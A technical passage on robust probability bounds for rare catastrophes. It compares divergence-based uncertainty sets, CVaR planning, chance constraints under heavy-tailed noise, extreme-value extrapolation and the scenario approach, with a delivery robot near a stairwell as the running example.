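How much the nominal model can understate the probability of a catastrophe depends on how the planner measures modelling error. As before, p is the true probability of the catastrophe and q is the nominal one, but both now refer to a whole run. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) derives the worst model for a broad class of measures that includes KL divergence. This model multiplies the nominal probability of every catastrophic outcome by one factor, and that of every other outcome by another factor slightly below 1.

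Suppose a model multiplied the probabilities of some catastrophic outcomes by more than others. Because these measures are convex, replacing the factors with their average would leave p unchanged and could not increase the divergence. Any reduction in divergence would leave room to raise p further. The problem therefore reduces to two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, and we can solve it for each measure in turn. We take q to be one in a million.

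A total variation distance of 0.01 allows p = q + 0.01.

A KL divergence of 0.01 allows p to rise to about 0.0016, the value at which the formula for KL divergence with two outcomes equals 0.01. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) derive this equation for the tail of a distribution in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same equation to find the worst-case probability that a system stays in its current state.

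*Chi-square divergence* is the mean, under the nominal model, of the squared relative error in each outcome's probability. If the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, and catastrophe has probability q under the nominal model and p under the true model, the divergence is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). A divergence of 0.01 therefore allows p to be as high as q + 0.1√(q(1 − q)), which is about 0.0001 when q is 0.000001.

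A likelihood-ratio bound of 1.5 allows p = 1.5q.

The last column of the table gives the most that the expected value of a return between 0 and 1 can change within the same set, whatever the return's nominal distribution.

| Uncertainty set | Worst true probability | Multiple of the nominal one | Largest change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation up to 0.01 | 0.010001 | 10,001 | 0.010 |
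| KL divergence up to 0.01 | 0.0016 | about 1,570 | 0.071 |
| Chi-square divergence up to 0.01 | 0.0001 | 101 | 0.050 |
| Likelihood ratio up to 1.5 | 0.0000015 | 1.5 | 0.333 |

The likelihood-ratio set allows by far the largest change in return and by far the smallest rise in the probability of catastrophe. For example, suppose a policy earns 1 on a third of its runs and 0 on the others. A model that makes each bad run 1.5 times as probable raises their total probability from two thirds to one, so the expected return falls from a third to zero. The total variation set limits the loss in expected return to a hundredth of the return scale, but it allows a one-in-a-million catastrophe to become a one-in-a-hundred catastrophe.

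A radius of 0.01 means something different in each measure. To make the measures comparable, we can choose each radius so that the return can change by at most 0.01.

| Measure | Radius | Largest multiple of a one-in-a-million probability |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 10,001 |
| KL divergence | 0.0002 | 63 |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.0004 | 21 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.0101 | 1.01 |

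A planner who knows only that the modelling error can reduce the return by at most 1% knows almost nothing about how accurate the model's probability of catastrophe is. That estimate may be right to within about 1%, or it may be 10,000 times too low.

The measures also differ in how much making the nominal system safer lowers the worst-case probability of catastrophe. Suppose engineers reduce the nominal probability from one in a million to one in a billion. With the radii in the first table, the worst-case probability stays at about 0.01 under total variation, halves to 0.0008 under KL divergence, and falls by a factor of 32 under chi-square divergence. It falls by the full factor of 1,000 only with the likelihood-ratio set.

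### A bound between KL divergence and the likelihood ratio

Atar and colleagues bound rare events with *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures that has KL divergence at one end and the likelihood-ratio bound at the other. Let L be the ratio of an outcome's true probability to its nominal probability, and let E be the average under the nominal model. KL divergence is E[L ln L]. Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is ln(E[L^α]) / (α − 1). Raising L to a high power gives more weight to the outcomes whose probability the nominal model understates most.

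The bound on a catastrophe A takes two lines to prove. Write 1_A for a quantity that equals 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. The true probability of the catastrophe is then

p = E[L · 1_A].

Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product of two nonnegative quantities. If 1/α + 1/β = 1, then E[XY] is at most E[X^α]^(1/α) times E[Y^β]^(1/β). Put X = L and Y = 1_A. Since 1_A is always 0 or 1, raising it to a power changes nothing, and its average is q. Therefore

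p ≤ E[L^α]^(1/α) · q^(1 − 1/α).

The exponent on q determines how strongly a low catastrophe probability under the model limits the true probability. With α = 2, the bound contains the square root of q, so a nominal probability of one in a million gives an upper bound of only about one in a thousand, even when the first factor is close to 1. With α = 10, the bound is the first factor times about 4 in a million. As α grows without limit, the bound becomes Mq, where M is the largest value of L. As α falls towards 1, the exponent falls to 0 and the bound becomes uninformative.

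*Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference using the moments of the log-likelihood ratio, ln L. KL divergence is the first moment, the average of ln L under the true model. It is enough to bound ordinary quantities such as a return, but bounding the probability of a rare event requires control over all the moments, because a few outcomes with an enormous ratio hardly affect the average.

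Atar and colleagues give an example in which the extra information makes the bound much tighter. A quantity starts at 0 and follows Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, with a standard deviation of 1 after one unit of time. A catastrophe occurs if it rises above 4 within that unit of time. Under the nominal model, which has no drift, the probability is 6.3 in 100,000. The true process may drift up or down at a rate of at most 0.1, which may depend on the current position. The best order of Rényi divergence, about 44, gives a bound of 9.8 in 100,000. This is nearly exact, since a constant upward drift of 0.1 gives a probability of 9.4 in 100,000. A planner who knew only the KL divergence, which is 0.005 for that drift, would have to allow for about 200 in 100,000.

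A bound on the likelihood ratio preserves rarity best, but Birrell and colleagues object that a finite bound is often too much to assume. They fit a model to the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries, very few of which failed early. Suppose the probability of failure before time t is t⁴ under such a model but t³ in reality, for t between 0 and 1. At t = 0.01, the probability is one in 100 million under the model and one in a million in reality. The true probability is therefore 100 times the model's, and this ratio grows without limit as t shrinks, so no finite likelihood-ratio bound exists, although the KL divergence is only 0.046.

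Rényi divergence still works in this case. E[L^α] is finite for every α below 4, so the exponent in the bound can get arbitrarily close to 3/4, and (t⁴)^(3/4) = t³. The highest usable order depends on how much faster early failures can occur than the model predicts. The planner must know or assume that order.

### Sensitivity to a single parameter

Often only a parameter of the model, such as a friction coefficient, is uncertain, while the model's form is taken as correct. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, define the sensitivity of a rare event as the relative change in its probability per unit change in the parameter. The *score* of a run is the rate at which the logarithm of its probability changes with the parameter, and the sensitivity equals the average score over the runs in which the event happens.

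The standard tool for ordinary averages is the Cramér–Rao inequality, which uses the variance of the score, known as the Fisher information F. For an event of probability q it limits the sensitivity to

√F · √((1 − q)/q).

At q = one in 100 million, the second factor is 10,000. Dupuis and colleagues consider this bound useless because they expect the real sensitivity of a rare event to be moderate. The bound is so large because a variance of 1 allows a score of 10,000 on an event this rare, even if no outcome in the model has a score that high.

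Their own bound uses the whole distribution of the score W. For every event with probability e^(−M) or more, the sensitivity is at most the smallest value, over all α above 0, of

(ln E[e^(αW)] + M) / α.

A planner can compute this once and apply it to every event rarer than a given threshold, without simulating each one. It can also identify parameters that hardly matter.

Two models show why this is an improvement. Both have a Fisher information of about 1 and a nominal catastrophe probability of one in 100 million. In the first, a catastrophe occurs when a normally distributed quantity with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds a high limit, and the uncertain parameter is the quantity's mean. In the second, the uncertain parameter is the share of the robot's sensor failures that have a common cause, which is nominally zero.

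| Uncertain parameter | Actual sensitivity | Bound of Dupuis and colleagues | Cramér–Rao bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a normal distribution | 5.8 | 6.1 | 10,000 |
| Share of failures with a common cause | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | 10,000 |

(For the first row, the paper's worked formula gives a bound of √(2M + 1), but its theorem gives √(2M), which is 6.1 here.) The probability of catastrophe rises by about 6% if the mean is off by a hundredth of a standard deviation, but it is multiplied by 101 if one sensor failure in a hundred has a common cause. The Cramér–Rao bound does not distinguish between these two cases.

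The sensitivity index distinguishes them only if the planner included the right parameter in the model. The original planner assumed independent failures, so the model had no common-cause share to vary. Varying the parameters it did have, the two failure rates, would have revealed nothing alarming, because if one rate is 1% too low, the hazard is also 1% too low.

### Transitions that the nominal model rules out

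All of these bounds multiply the nominal probability q by a factor or raise it to a power, so they give p = 0 when q = 0. A planner who has left out a way of falling will therefore calculate a worst-case risk of exactly zero from it, and increasing the radius will not change the result.

If the omitted transition actually makes the robot fall with probability one in 100,000 per trip, the robot again has a 1% chance of falling in 1,000 trips, and its expected return is again only 0.5% lower. The KL divergence from the true model to the nominal model is infinite, because the nominal model gives zero probability to a transition that can happen, but a designer looking at the score would hardly notice a difference between the two models.

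Reversing the KL divergence so that it averages over the nominal model makes it finite. A radius of 0.01 then admits a new event with a probability of up to 0.00995, almost the same as under total variation. A Wasserstein set, which limits how far probability moves on average, also admits new events. A radius of one millimetre allows one two-thousandth of the probability to move two metres, which may be enough to put the robot on the stairs. Birghila and colleagues prove that for the usual version of the Wasserstein distance, the worst-case tail probability is roughly the radius divided by the distance to the limit, no matter how thin the nominal tail is. Sets that include unforeseen transitions therefore allow them probabilities too high for any planner to accept near a stairwell.

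Another common fix is to give every conceivable transition a small minimum probability. The worst-case probability then depends on a number the planner made up. With a likelihood-ratio bound of 1.5, a minimum of one in a million gives a worst case of 1.5 in a million, and a minimum of one in a billion gives 1.5 in a billion. A KL set of radius 0.01 gives a much higher worst case, about one in a thousand, and changing the minimum by a factor of a thousand only halves or doubles it. The fix also misses transitions to states that nobody has listed, since they get no minimum.

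### How the error grows over a long run

Suppose no outcome of a single step is more than 1.01 times as probable under the true model as under the nominal one. Over 1,000 steps these ratios multiply, so a whole run can be 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as probable. Total variation distances only add across steps. A bound on the probability ratio therefore loosens fastest over many steps, even though it protects best against a rare event in a single step.

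The probability of a catastrophe can grow by the factor of 21,000. For example, suppose a robot stuck under a desk overheats if it is still there after 1,000 steps. Under the nominal model, it has a 1.37% chance of freeing itself at each step, so it overheats about once in every million times it gets stuck. If the true chance is 0.39%, the probability of remaining stuck at each step rises from 98.63% to 99.61%, a ratio of 1.01. The robot now overheats about 2% of the times it gets stuck. It overheats only if it remains stuck through all 1,000 steps, so the ratio of 1.01 compounds 1,000 times.

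Most catastrophes depend on a mixture of good and bad outcomes and are less sensitive to model error. Suppose a robot's position estimate slips left or right at each step, with equal probability under the nominal model, and the robot drives off an edge if at least 575 of 1,000 slips go left. The nominal probability of this accident is about one in a million. If the true probability of a left slip is 50.5%, the likelihood ratio for each left slip is again 1.01, but the accident becomes only about 4.5 times as likely.

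A planner can avoid the compounding if the nominal hazard per step is at most h in every state and for every action. If the likelihood ratio for one step is at most M, the true hazard is then at most Mh in every state, and the probability of catastrophe over n steps is at most nMh. For h = one in 100 million, M = 1.01 and n = 1,000, this bound is 1.01 in 100,000. Multiplying the nominal bound for the whole run, one in 100,000, by M^n (about 21,000) would give 21%.

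The hazard must be low in every state, not just on average, because the true system may spend more of its time in the dangerous states than the model predicts. Suppose the robot is safe except at the edge of the stairs, which it reaches only after ten slips in a row. If each slip is 1.2 times as probable as the planner's model predicts, any particular run of ten is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as probable. The exponent is the number of failures that must happen in a row, which can be far smaller than the number of steps.

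Rényi divergence also adds up over independent steps, so the bound on p contains a factor that grows exponentially with n. Atar and colleagues apply the bound to a queue whose buffer grows in proportion to the number of steps. The nominal probability of an overflow then shrinks exponentially, so the bound still guarantees that overflows are rare if the error per step is small enough. When the same robot runs for longer, the nominal probability of a fall doesn't shrink, because the robot has more chances to fall.

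### Conditional value at risk as protection against model error

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) of a cost is its average over the worst fraction τ of runs. Planners usually adopt it because they dislike bad outcomes, even when they trust the model. But CVaR is also the worst-case expected cost over a likelihood-ratio set with M = 1/τ. An opponent who can multiply the probability of any run by at most 1/τ raises the expected cost most by applying the full factor to the worst runs. The multiplied probabilities sum to 1 when those runs make up the worst fraction τ, so the expected cost is the average over that fraction.

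Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, show that optimizing CVaR over the worst fraction τ of runs in a Markov decision process is equivalent to planning against an opponent who can change the transition probabilities at every step. Along any possible run, the product of the ratios between the changed and original probabilities must stay at or below 1/τ, so a large increase at one step leaves less room for increases at the others. Robust sets that let the opponent pick the worst model separately at every step have no such shared limit on the product. Even if each step's ratio is capped at 1.01, the opponent can multiply the probability of a 1,000-step run by about 21,000. To allow as large a factor with CVaR, a planner would have to average over only the worst 0.005% of runs.

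For the robot with two sensors, the true probability of any run is at most about 1,000 times its nominal probability. The ratios do not compound here, because the run ends with the first fall. A planner can therefore guard against this error by using the nominal model and judging each policy by its worst 0.1% of runs. One in a hundred of those runs contains a fall, and the average return over all those runs is 995, the same as the true expected return.

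An average of 995 out of 1,000 would alarm nobody. Like the expected return, the CVaR of the return barely reflects the falls unless τ is so small that falls make up much of the tail. It is 950 with τ = one in 10,000 and 500 with τ = one in 100,000. If a planner applies CVaR to the catastrophe itself, counting a fall as 1 and everything else as 0, the result is the nominal probability divided by τ, which is 1%. That does show the problem, and limiting this CVaR is equivalent to setting an ordinary limit on the nominal risk that is 1,000 times as strict.

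Chow and colleagues offered a proof that their algorithm, which treats the remaining budget as part of the state, finds the policy with the best CVaR. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refutes this with a counterexample. The algorithm swaps the order of two optimisations, which in effect lets the planner choose each action after seeing how the opponent has spent the budget, and no real planner has that information. The formula for evaluating a fixed policy and the link between CVaR and model error are still correct.

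The mistake can make a policy look better in the worst case than it is. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show that the algorithm can overestimate a policy's CVaR of return but never underestimates it. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this type is optimal for every initial τ, and recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. Hau and colleagues note that older methods, which track the reward earned so far instead of the remaining budget, do not have this flaw.

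Like the likelihood-ratio set, CVaR cannot account for events with nominal probability zero. Godbout and Durand observe that the opponent can only multiply probabilities, so these events stay at zero for every τ. The same is true of *entropic value at risk*, a related measure that Hau and colleagues describe as the worst-case average over a KL set with radius −ln τ.

### Are the worst cases plausible?

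The multiples in the tables come from worst-case models, and there are good reasons to doubt that real errors look like them. Blanchet and Murthy show that every KL set around a common type of distribution, however small its radius, contains models with implausibly heavy tails. The worst-case average loss can then be infinite, and they call such an analysis "neither useful nor interesting". *What's in a ball?* (2015) raises the same objection for heavy-tailed nominal models and concludes that a worst-case analysis is only as convincing as the choice of divergence. Blanchet and Murthy prefer Rényi divergence with an order above 1, which allows heavier tails than the nominal model but excludes the most extreme ones.

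The model that produces the 0.0016 in the first table is peculiar because it makes every catastrophic outcome about 1,570 times as probable and reduces the probability of everything else by about 0.16%. A slippery floor, by contrast, would also change how the robot brakes and turns on ordinary trips. The table compares three errors, each with a KL divergence of 0.01, for a normally distributed quantity that exceeds its limit once in a million runs.

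| Error in the model | Multiple of the nominal probability |
|---|---|
| Mean too low by 0.14 standard deviations | 2 |
| True standard deviation 10% larger | 8 |
| Worst case in the KL set | about 1,570 |

If the planner knows that the error is of the first or second kind, the worst case is irrelevant, and guarding against it lowers performance needlessly.

An ordinary mistake about the independence of the two sensors brings the hazard within 2% of the worst case for a model error of that size. The KL divergence between the true and nominal models of a single trip is about 0.00006. The worst model at that distance has a hazard of 1.016 in 100,000, and the real building has a hazard of 1.001 in 100,000. The mistake has this effect because the sensors matter only in the rare case when both fail. Similarly, a hidden fault in a backup brake, alarm or emergency shutdown can greatly raise the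 hazard without affecting normal operation.

Ruling out such models requires knowledge of the catastrophe itself. A planner might have physical reasons to believe that whatever makes a fall more likely must also disturb ordinary trips by a known amount. That would justify a parametric model or a bound on a high-order Rényi divergence. The planner would also need a complete list of the ways to fall.

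To be sure that the true hazard is at most twice the nominal one, the planner must know that no more than one sensor failure in 10,000 has a common cause. Data from the real system may not be enough to establish this, because each sensor fails only once in 10,000 trips and would take about 100 million trips to fail 10,000 times.

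## Chance constraints in control when the noise distribution is wrong

Control engineers can usually measure the mean and variance of a machine's noise, and they often assume the noise is Gaussian. If it isn't, the machine may break its limits a thousand times as often as they calculated, even though its expected cost is exactly what they predicted.

Suppose the delivery robot drives along a line 9.5 centimetres from the edge of the stairwell. At each step the controller cancels the deviation it has just measured, while bumps and wheel slip add a new one. The next deviation therefore equals the noise from that step, which has mean zero and standard deviation 2 centimetres. The edge is 4.75 standard deviations from the line. The cost of a step is the square of the deviation, so the expected cost is 4.

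With Gaussian noise, the robot crosses the edge with a probability of one in a million per step. If the noise instead follows a Student's t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same variance, the probability is about 1.3 in 1,000. This distribution is also a symmetric bell curve, but its tail shrinks only with the fourth power of the distance. The expected cost is still 4, because the average of a square depends only on the mean and the variance. In any linear system with a linear controller and a quadratic cost, the expected cost likewise depends only on the mean and variance of the noise, as long as the noise is independent from step to step.

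| Distance to the edge, in standard deviations | Gaussian noise | Student-t noise | Any noise, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.66% | 10% |
| 4.75 | 0.0001% | 0.13% | 4.2% |

An engineer who counted how often the noise deviated by more than two standard deviations would find almost no difference between Gaussian and Student-t noise. But over 100 steps, the robot has a 0.01% chance of crossing the edge under Gaussian noise and a 12% chance under Student-t noise.

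The last column comes from *Cantelli's inequality*. For noise with a known mean and variance, the probability of exceeding the mean by k standard deviations or more is at most 1/(1 + k²). The worst noise for this robot pushes it exactly 9.5 centimetres towards the edge on 4.2% of steps and 0.42 centimetres away from it on the rest. Real floors don't behave like that, but an engineer who knows only the mean and variance can't rule it out. To keep the risk at one in a million per step, the robot needs 9.5 centimetres of clearance if the noise is Gaussian, about 59 centimetres if it is Student-t, and 20 metres if only the mean and variance are known.

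A slower controller helps a little, because the deviation then combines the noise of many steps, so its distribution is closer to a Gaussian. Suppose the controller removes only a tenth of the deviation at each step, and the distance to the edge is 4.75 times the deviation's standard deviation. Student-t noise still makes a crossing more than 100 times as probable as Gaussian noise does, because a single large noise value can carry the robot over the edge.

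### The same bound in a Markov decision process

Cantelli's inequality also gives a guarantee on returns. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, study a planner who knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards. The rewards are random, stay the same throughout the run, and have a known mean and covariance. The planner wants the highest return that a policy reaches with probability 1 − ε. For a given policy, that return is its mean minus κ standard deviations, where

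κ = √((1 − ε)/ε).

At a risk level of 5%, κ is 4.36, compared with 1.64 if the rewards are normally distributed. This can change which policy is best. Suppose one route earns 300 on average with a standard deviation of 20, and another earns 250 with a standard deviation of 5. With normal rewards, the first route earns at least 267 with 95% probability, and the second at least 242. If the rewards can have any distribution with these means and standard deviations, the guaranteed levels fall to 213 and 228, so the second route is better.

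Standard solvers handle this problem efficiently, and the problem has the same form for divergence sets around a normal distribution. If the planner adds the fact that rewards can't be negative, the equivalent problem is much harder and belongs to a class that is NP-hard in general. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in the transition probabilities, which are the main danger near a stairwell. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work by Delage and Mannor, who treated the transition probabilities as random instead. That version is intractable, so planners have to approximate it.

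### How strict the nominal constraint has to be

Most engineers know more about the noise than its mean and variance but less than its exact distribution. They can therefore require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set around a nominal one. For many such sets, this amounts to enforcing the constraint under the nominal distribution with a stricter risk level, which Jiang and Guan (2016) call the *perturbed risk level*. If the original risk level is ε, the perturbed risk level is the largest number ε̂ such that any event with nominal probability at most ε̂ has probability at most ε under every distribution in the set.

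This reverses the calculation for a one-in-a-million event in the previous section. The engineer fixes the worst true probability, ε, and solves for the nominal probability, ε̂. With a likelihood-ratio bound M, ε̂ is ε/M. With a total variation radius δ, it is ε − δ, or zero if δ is larger than ε. With a chi-square radius δ, it is close to ε²/δ when ε is much smaller than δ, so making the target ten times stricter makes the nominal constraint 100 times stricter. With KL divergence, ε̂ shrinks exponentially as ε falls.

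Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, compare these sets on 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each measure, they looked for the normal distribution at the centre of the smallest set containing all 25. The target violation probability was 1%. The last column of the table shows how far from zero each result requires an upper limit to be.

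| Set | Standard deviation of the nominal distribution | Radius | Perturbed risk level | Distance of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 2.03 | 2.05 | 0.0049 | 5.4 |
| Chi-square | 1.75 | 0.36 | 0.0003 | 6.1 |
| KL divergence | 1.59 | 0.19 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Hellinger distance | 1.48 | 0.23 | 0 | none is enough |
| Total variation | 1.59 | 0.24 | 0 | none is enough |

(Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the two densities. For KL divergence taken under the true distribution, the exact level is about two in 100 billion, which is why a finite distance exists.)

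The likelihood-ratio set does best by a wide margin, and Heinlein and colleagues recommend it for small risk levels. The other sets allow more for targets above about 40%, but nobody sets a safety limit's target that high. The comparison also favors the likelihood ratio because all 25 candidates are normal. A normal distribution has a finite likelihood ratio to the nominal one only if the nominal one is wider, so the fitted standard deviation is just above the largest in the group. An engineer who was sure the noise was one of these 25 could also check them one by one. Even the most extreme distribution in the range, with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, requires a distance of only 5.7.

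Student-t noise has an infinite likelihood ratio to every Gaussian, so this method cannot protect the robot at the stairwell if the nominal distribution is Gaussian. It works if the engineer makes the Student-t distribution the nominal one, because a set with M = 1.66 then also covers Gaussian noise of the same variance. At a target of one in a million, the robot needs about 67 centimetres of clearance. Heinlein and colleagues treat the nominal distribution as a design choice for this reason. The engineer has to start from the heaviest tail that seems possible and accept that the robot will need more floor space.

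### What a divergence set contains in the tail

The KL divergence from the Student-t noise to the Gaussian is 0.084. The set of distributions within that KL divergence of the Gaussian therefore includes the Student-t noise, and the crossing probability over this set can be as high as 1%, about eight times the true probability. The chi-square divergence from the Student-t noise to the Gaussian is infinite, as is every Rényi divergence of order above 1. No chi-square set around a Gaussian contains the Student-t noise, however large its radius.

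*What's in a ball?* works out in general which tails each kind of set contains. A KL set around a Gaussian contains distributions with nearly any tail that leaves the variance finite. A KL set around an exponential distribution contains those with nearly any tail that leaves the mean finite, and one around a lognormal distribution contains even models with an infinite mean. Sets based on Rényi divergence of order α are much narrower. The heaviest tails they contain around a Gaussian are also Gaussian, with a variance of up to α/(α − 1) times the nominal one. For α = 2, this allows a standard deviation 1.41 times as large.

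A smaller radius still allows heavy-tailed noise. Suppose the robot drives over grit on one step in a hundred, and the noise is Student-t on those steps and Gaussian on the rest. The KL divergence from the Gaussian is now less than 0.00084, but the crossing probability is still 14 times the nominal one at 4.75 standard deviations and about 10¹⁷ times at 10. Whatever radius the engineer picks, a small enough share of heavy-tailed noise keeps the divergence below it, and far enough from the mean that noise still accounts for nearly all of the crossing probability.

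| Set around a Gaussian | Heaviest tails it contains | What the engineer must know |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Nearly any with a finite variance | The variance is finite |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | Gaussian, up to 1.41 times as wide | The true tail is Gaussian and at most that wide |
| Likelihood ratio up to M | M times the nominal tail | The nominal tail is wide enough |
| Wasserstein distance | Probability about equal to the radius divided by the distance | How far the noise is displaced on average |

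The engineer must also know that the radius is large enough. But in every row, choosing the measure means assuming something about the tail, and no choice of radius can remove that assumption.

For nominal models between the exponential and the power law, such as the lognormal, *What's in a ball?* proposes a tailored divergence. For a chosen θ above 1, the resulting set contains models whose average of X^θ is finite and excludes those with clearly heavier tails. The paper applies this to a Weibull model of solar particle storms, which affect the safety of spacecraft crews. In this example, the worst-case average over a KL set is infinite, and Rényi sets exclude power-law tails. The new set gives a finite answer that allows for power laws, but the user must supply θ. The authors expect a risk engineer to have a realistic idea of its value.

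Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, measures how much caution each set adds as the engineer looks further into the tail, using conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction τ of cases. For the common version of the Wasserstein distance, the worst case adds the radius divided by τ, whatever the nominal distribution. For the robot with Gaussian noise and a radius of a tenth of a millimetre, this raises the average deviation over the worst thousandth of steps from 6.7 to 16.7 centimetres, and over the worst millionth from 9.9 centimetres to 100 metres.

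A chi-square set has a smaller effect. Around a Gaussian, it multiplies the average over the worst cases by a factor that approaches 1.41 as τ shrinks. The effect is larger around a power law. If the nominal tail probability falls as the inverse cube of the distance, making τ a thousand times smaller raises the nominal average tenfold and the largest average within the set about a hundredfold.

### Extrapolating the tail from data

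If so much depends on the tail, the engineer could try to estimate it with extreme-value theory, which doesn't require a model of the whole distribution. By its central theorem, if the distribution of the largest of n independent measurements, suitably rescaled, converges as n grows, the limit must belong to a family with three parameters, a location, a scale and a shape. A positive shape means a power-law tail, zero means a tail that shrinks roughly exponentially or faster, and a negative shape means that the quantity has an upper limit. An engineer can divide the records into blocks, take the maximum of each block, fit the three parameters, and extrapolate to levels that no record has reached.

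The result can depend heavily on block size. Blanchet and Murthy drew 100 values from a power law with a true shape of 0.33. The estimated shape was 0.11 with blocks of 5, 0.22 with blocks of 10, and 0.72 with blocks of 15. Nothing in the data indicated which size to use.

Their remedy is to put a Rényi set around the fitted model. In the worst case, a set of order α multiplies the shape parameter by α/(α − 1), whatever the set's radius, so they choose α to bring the shape parameter to the upper end of its confidence interval. They then estimate the radius from the data. In one example, they use 48 years of rainfall records from south-west England to estimate the daily rainfall exceeded about once in 100 years. The fitted model gives 99 millimetres, with a margin of error of 18, and another standard method gives 106, with a margin of 41. The worst case over the Rényi set is 132 millimetres,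 which is usable for drainage design.

In a harder example, Blanchet and Murthy simulate 2,000 values of a quantity that is always either below 5 or above 55, to estimate the level it exceeds once in 1,000 times. For most block sizes, the standard method's 95% confidence interval lies far below the true level. The robust bound lies above the true level for every block size they tried, but to set the order they used the fact that the quantity has a finite mean, which they did not learn from the data.

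In a more favorable case, Birghila and colleagues fit a power-law tail to the largest 5% of 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims from the 1980s, then compare the worst cases over a Wasserstein set and a Hellinger-type set. Both are only slightly more cautious than the ordinary 95% confidence interval, which they take as a sign that the fitted model is good. A company whose robots have never come near the edge of the safe region has no large deviations to fit, unlike the insurers, who had about 108 large claims.

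Deo combines the two ideas. He extrapolates the nominal model's tail from a level that the data still cover, and measures distance from that model with a divergence that grows faster than any polynomial, which excludes models with heavier tails than the nominal one. Deo proves that, for a range of radii, the worst-case risk grows at the same rate as the true risk as τ shrinks. The ratio of the two risks approaches 1 for light tails, but for power laws only the ratio of their logarithms does, so the estimate can still be wrong by a constant factor.

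All of this assumes that the tail follows the same pattern beyond the data as within it. This may be reasonable for wheel slip on one kind of floor. But if the largest deviations come from something missing from the records, such as a person bumping into the robot, then the tail was fitted to deviations with a different cause.

### The scenario approach

*The scenario approach to robust control design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) uses samples of the noise instead of a model of its distribution. The engineer draws N samples and finds the best decision that satisfies the limit for all of them. For the robot, the decision is how far from the edge to drive, so the engineer uses the largest deviation in the sample. A new deviation is equally likely to have any rank among all N + 1, so it exceeds all N samples with probability 1/(N + 1). This holds for Gaussian noise, Student-t noise and any other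 continuous distribution.

The general theorem covers convex problems with d decision variables. Each sample set leads to a different decision, and an unlucky one may lead to a decision that violates the limit too often. The probability that the decision's violation probability exceeds ε is at most

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. This is the probability of seeing fewer than d violations in N trials if each trial has a violation probability of ε. With one decision variable, 95% confidence in a risk of at most 1% takes 299 samples, and with ten variables it takes about 1,570. A risk of one in a million takes about three million samples even with one variable. The arithmetic is the same as for a robot that has never fallen in n trips.

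The samples must come from the noise distribution that the robot will meet. An engineer who needs three million samples will probably use a simulator, which needs a noise distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian, the largest of the three million deviations is typically about 5 standard deviations, so the robot drives 10 centimetres from the edge. If the real noise is Student-t, the robot crosses the edge on about one step in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the one-in-a-million risk that the theorem gave with 95% confidence. If the samples had come from the real noise, the largest deviation would typically have been about 42 standard deviations, and the guarantee would have held.

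Heinlein and colleagues extend the theorem to samples from the wrong distribution. The engineer replaces ε in the formula with the perturbed risk level, which requires about M times as many samples when the likelihood ratio is at most M. The factor does not compound over the samples, because only the noise during operation differs from the model.

Heinlein and colleagues tested this on a simulated object that moves along a line, pushed by a controller that plans two steps ahead. The simulator draws the noise in position and velocity uniformly from a square. The real noise comes only from the four corners of the square, where it is four times as dense, so M = 4. With 1,000 samples, the ordinary theorem limits the average violation probability to 0.2%, and the corrected one to 0.8%. They computed 800 plans and ran each on 40,000 simulated trajectories with the real noise. The measured average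 was slightly below the corrected bound. So the correction is only slightly conservative when M is known, as it was here because they chose both distributions. The test doesn't show how an engineer would find M for a real machine.

### Sampling whole environments

Sampling the noise step by step can miss conditions that last all day, such as the floor that is wet one day in twenty. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) therefore applies the scenario approach to whole environments. In its example, a drone must reach a target without hitting obstacles, in wind that changes from day to day. Each day is a separate Markov decision process, and the planner knows neither its transition probabilities nor how often each kind of day occurs.

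The planner divides the sampled days into two groups and learns a policy from the first, by any method. On each day in the second group, the planner records flights and computes an interval for every transition probability from them. The worst model within those intervals gives a lower bound on the policy's performance that day, such as its probability of reaching the target. The planner then picks a performance level, and the theorem bounds the probability that the policy performs below that level on a new day. Schnitzer and colleagues had to extend the scenario approach because each day's lower bound is correct only with a certain confidence. The planner can also discard a few of the worst days, which raises both the guaranteed performance and the risk of a new day falling below it.

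If the planner knew each day's performance exactly, 59 days would be enough for 95% confidence that at most 5% of days fall below the worst one in the sample. Those 59 days would also include at least one wet day with 95% probability, even if nobody had thought to record the state of the floor. This improves on a model that averages over all days. However, lowering the bound from 5% to one day in 1,000 takes 2,995 days, or more than eight years of daily flights, and uncertainty about each day's performance adds to that.

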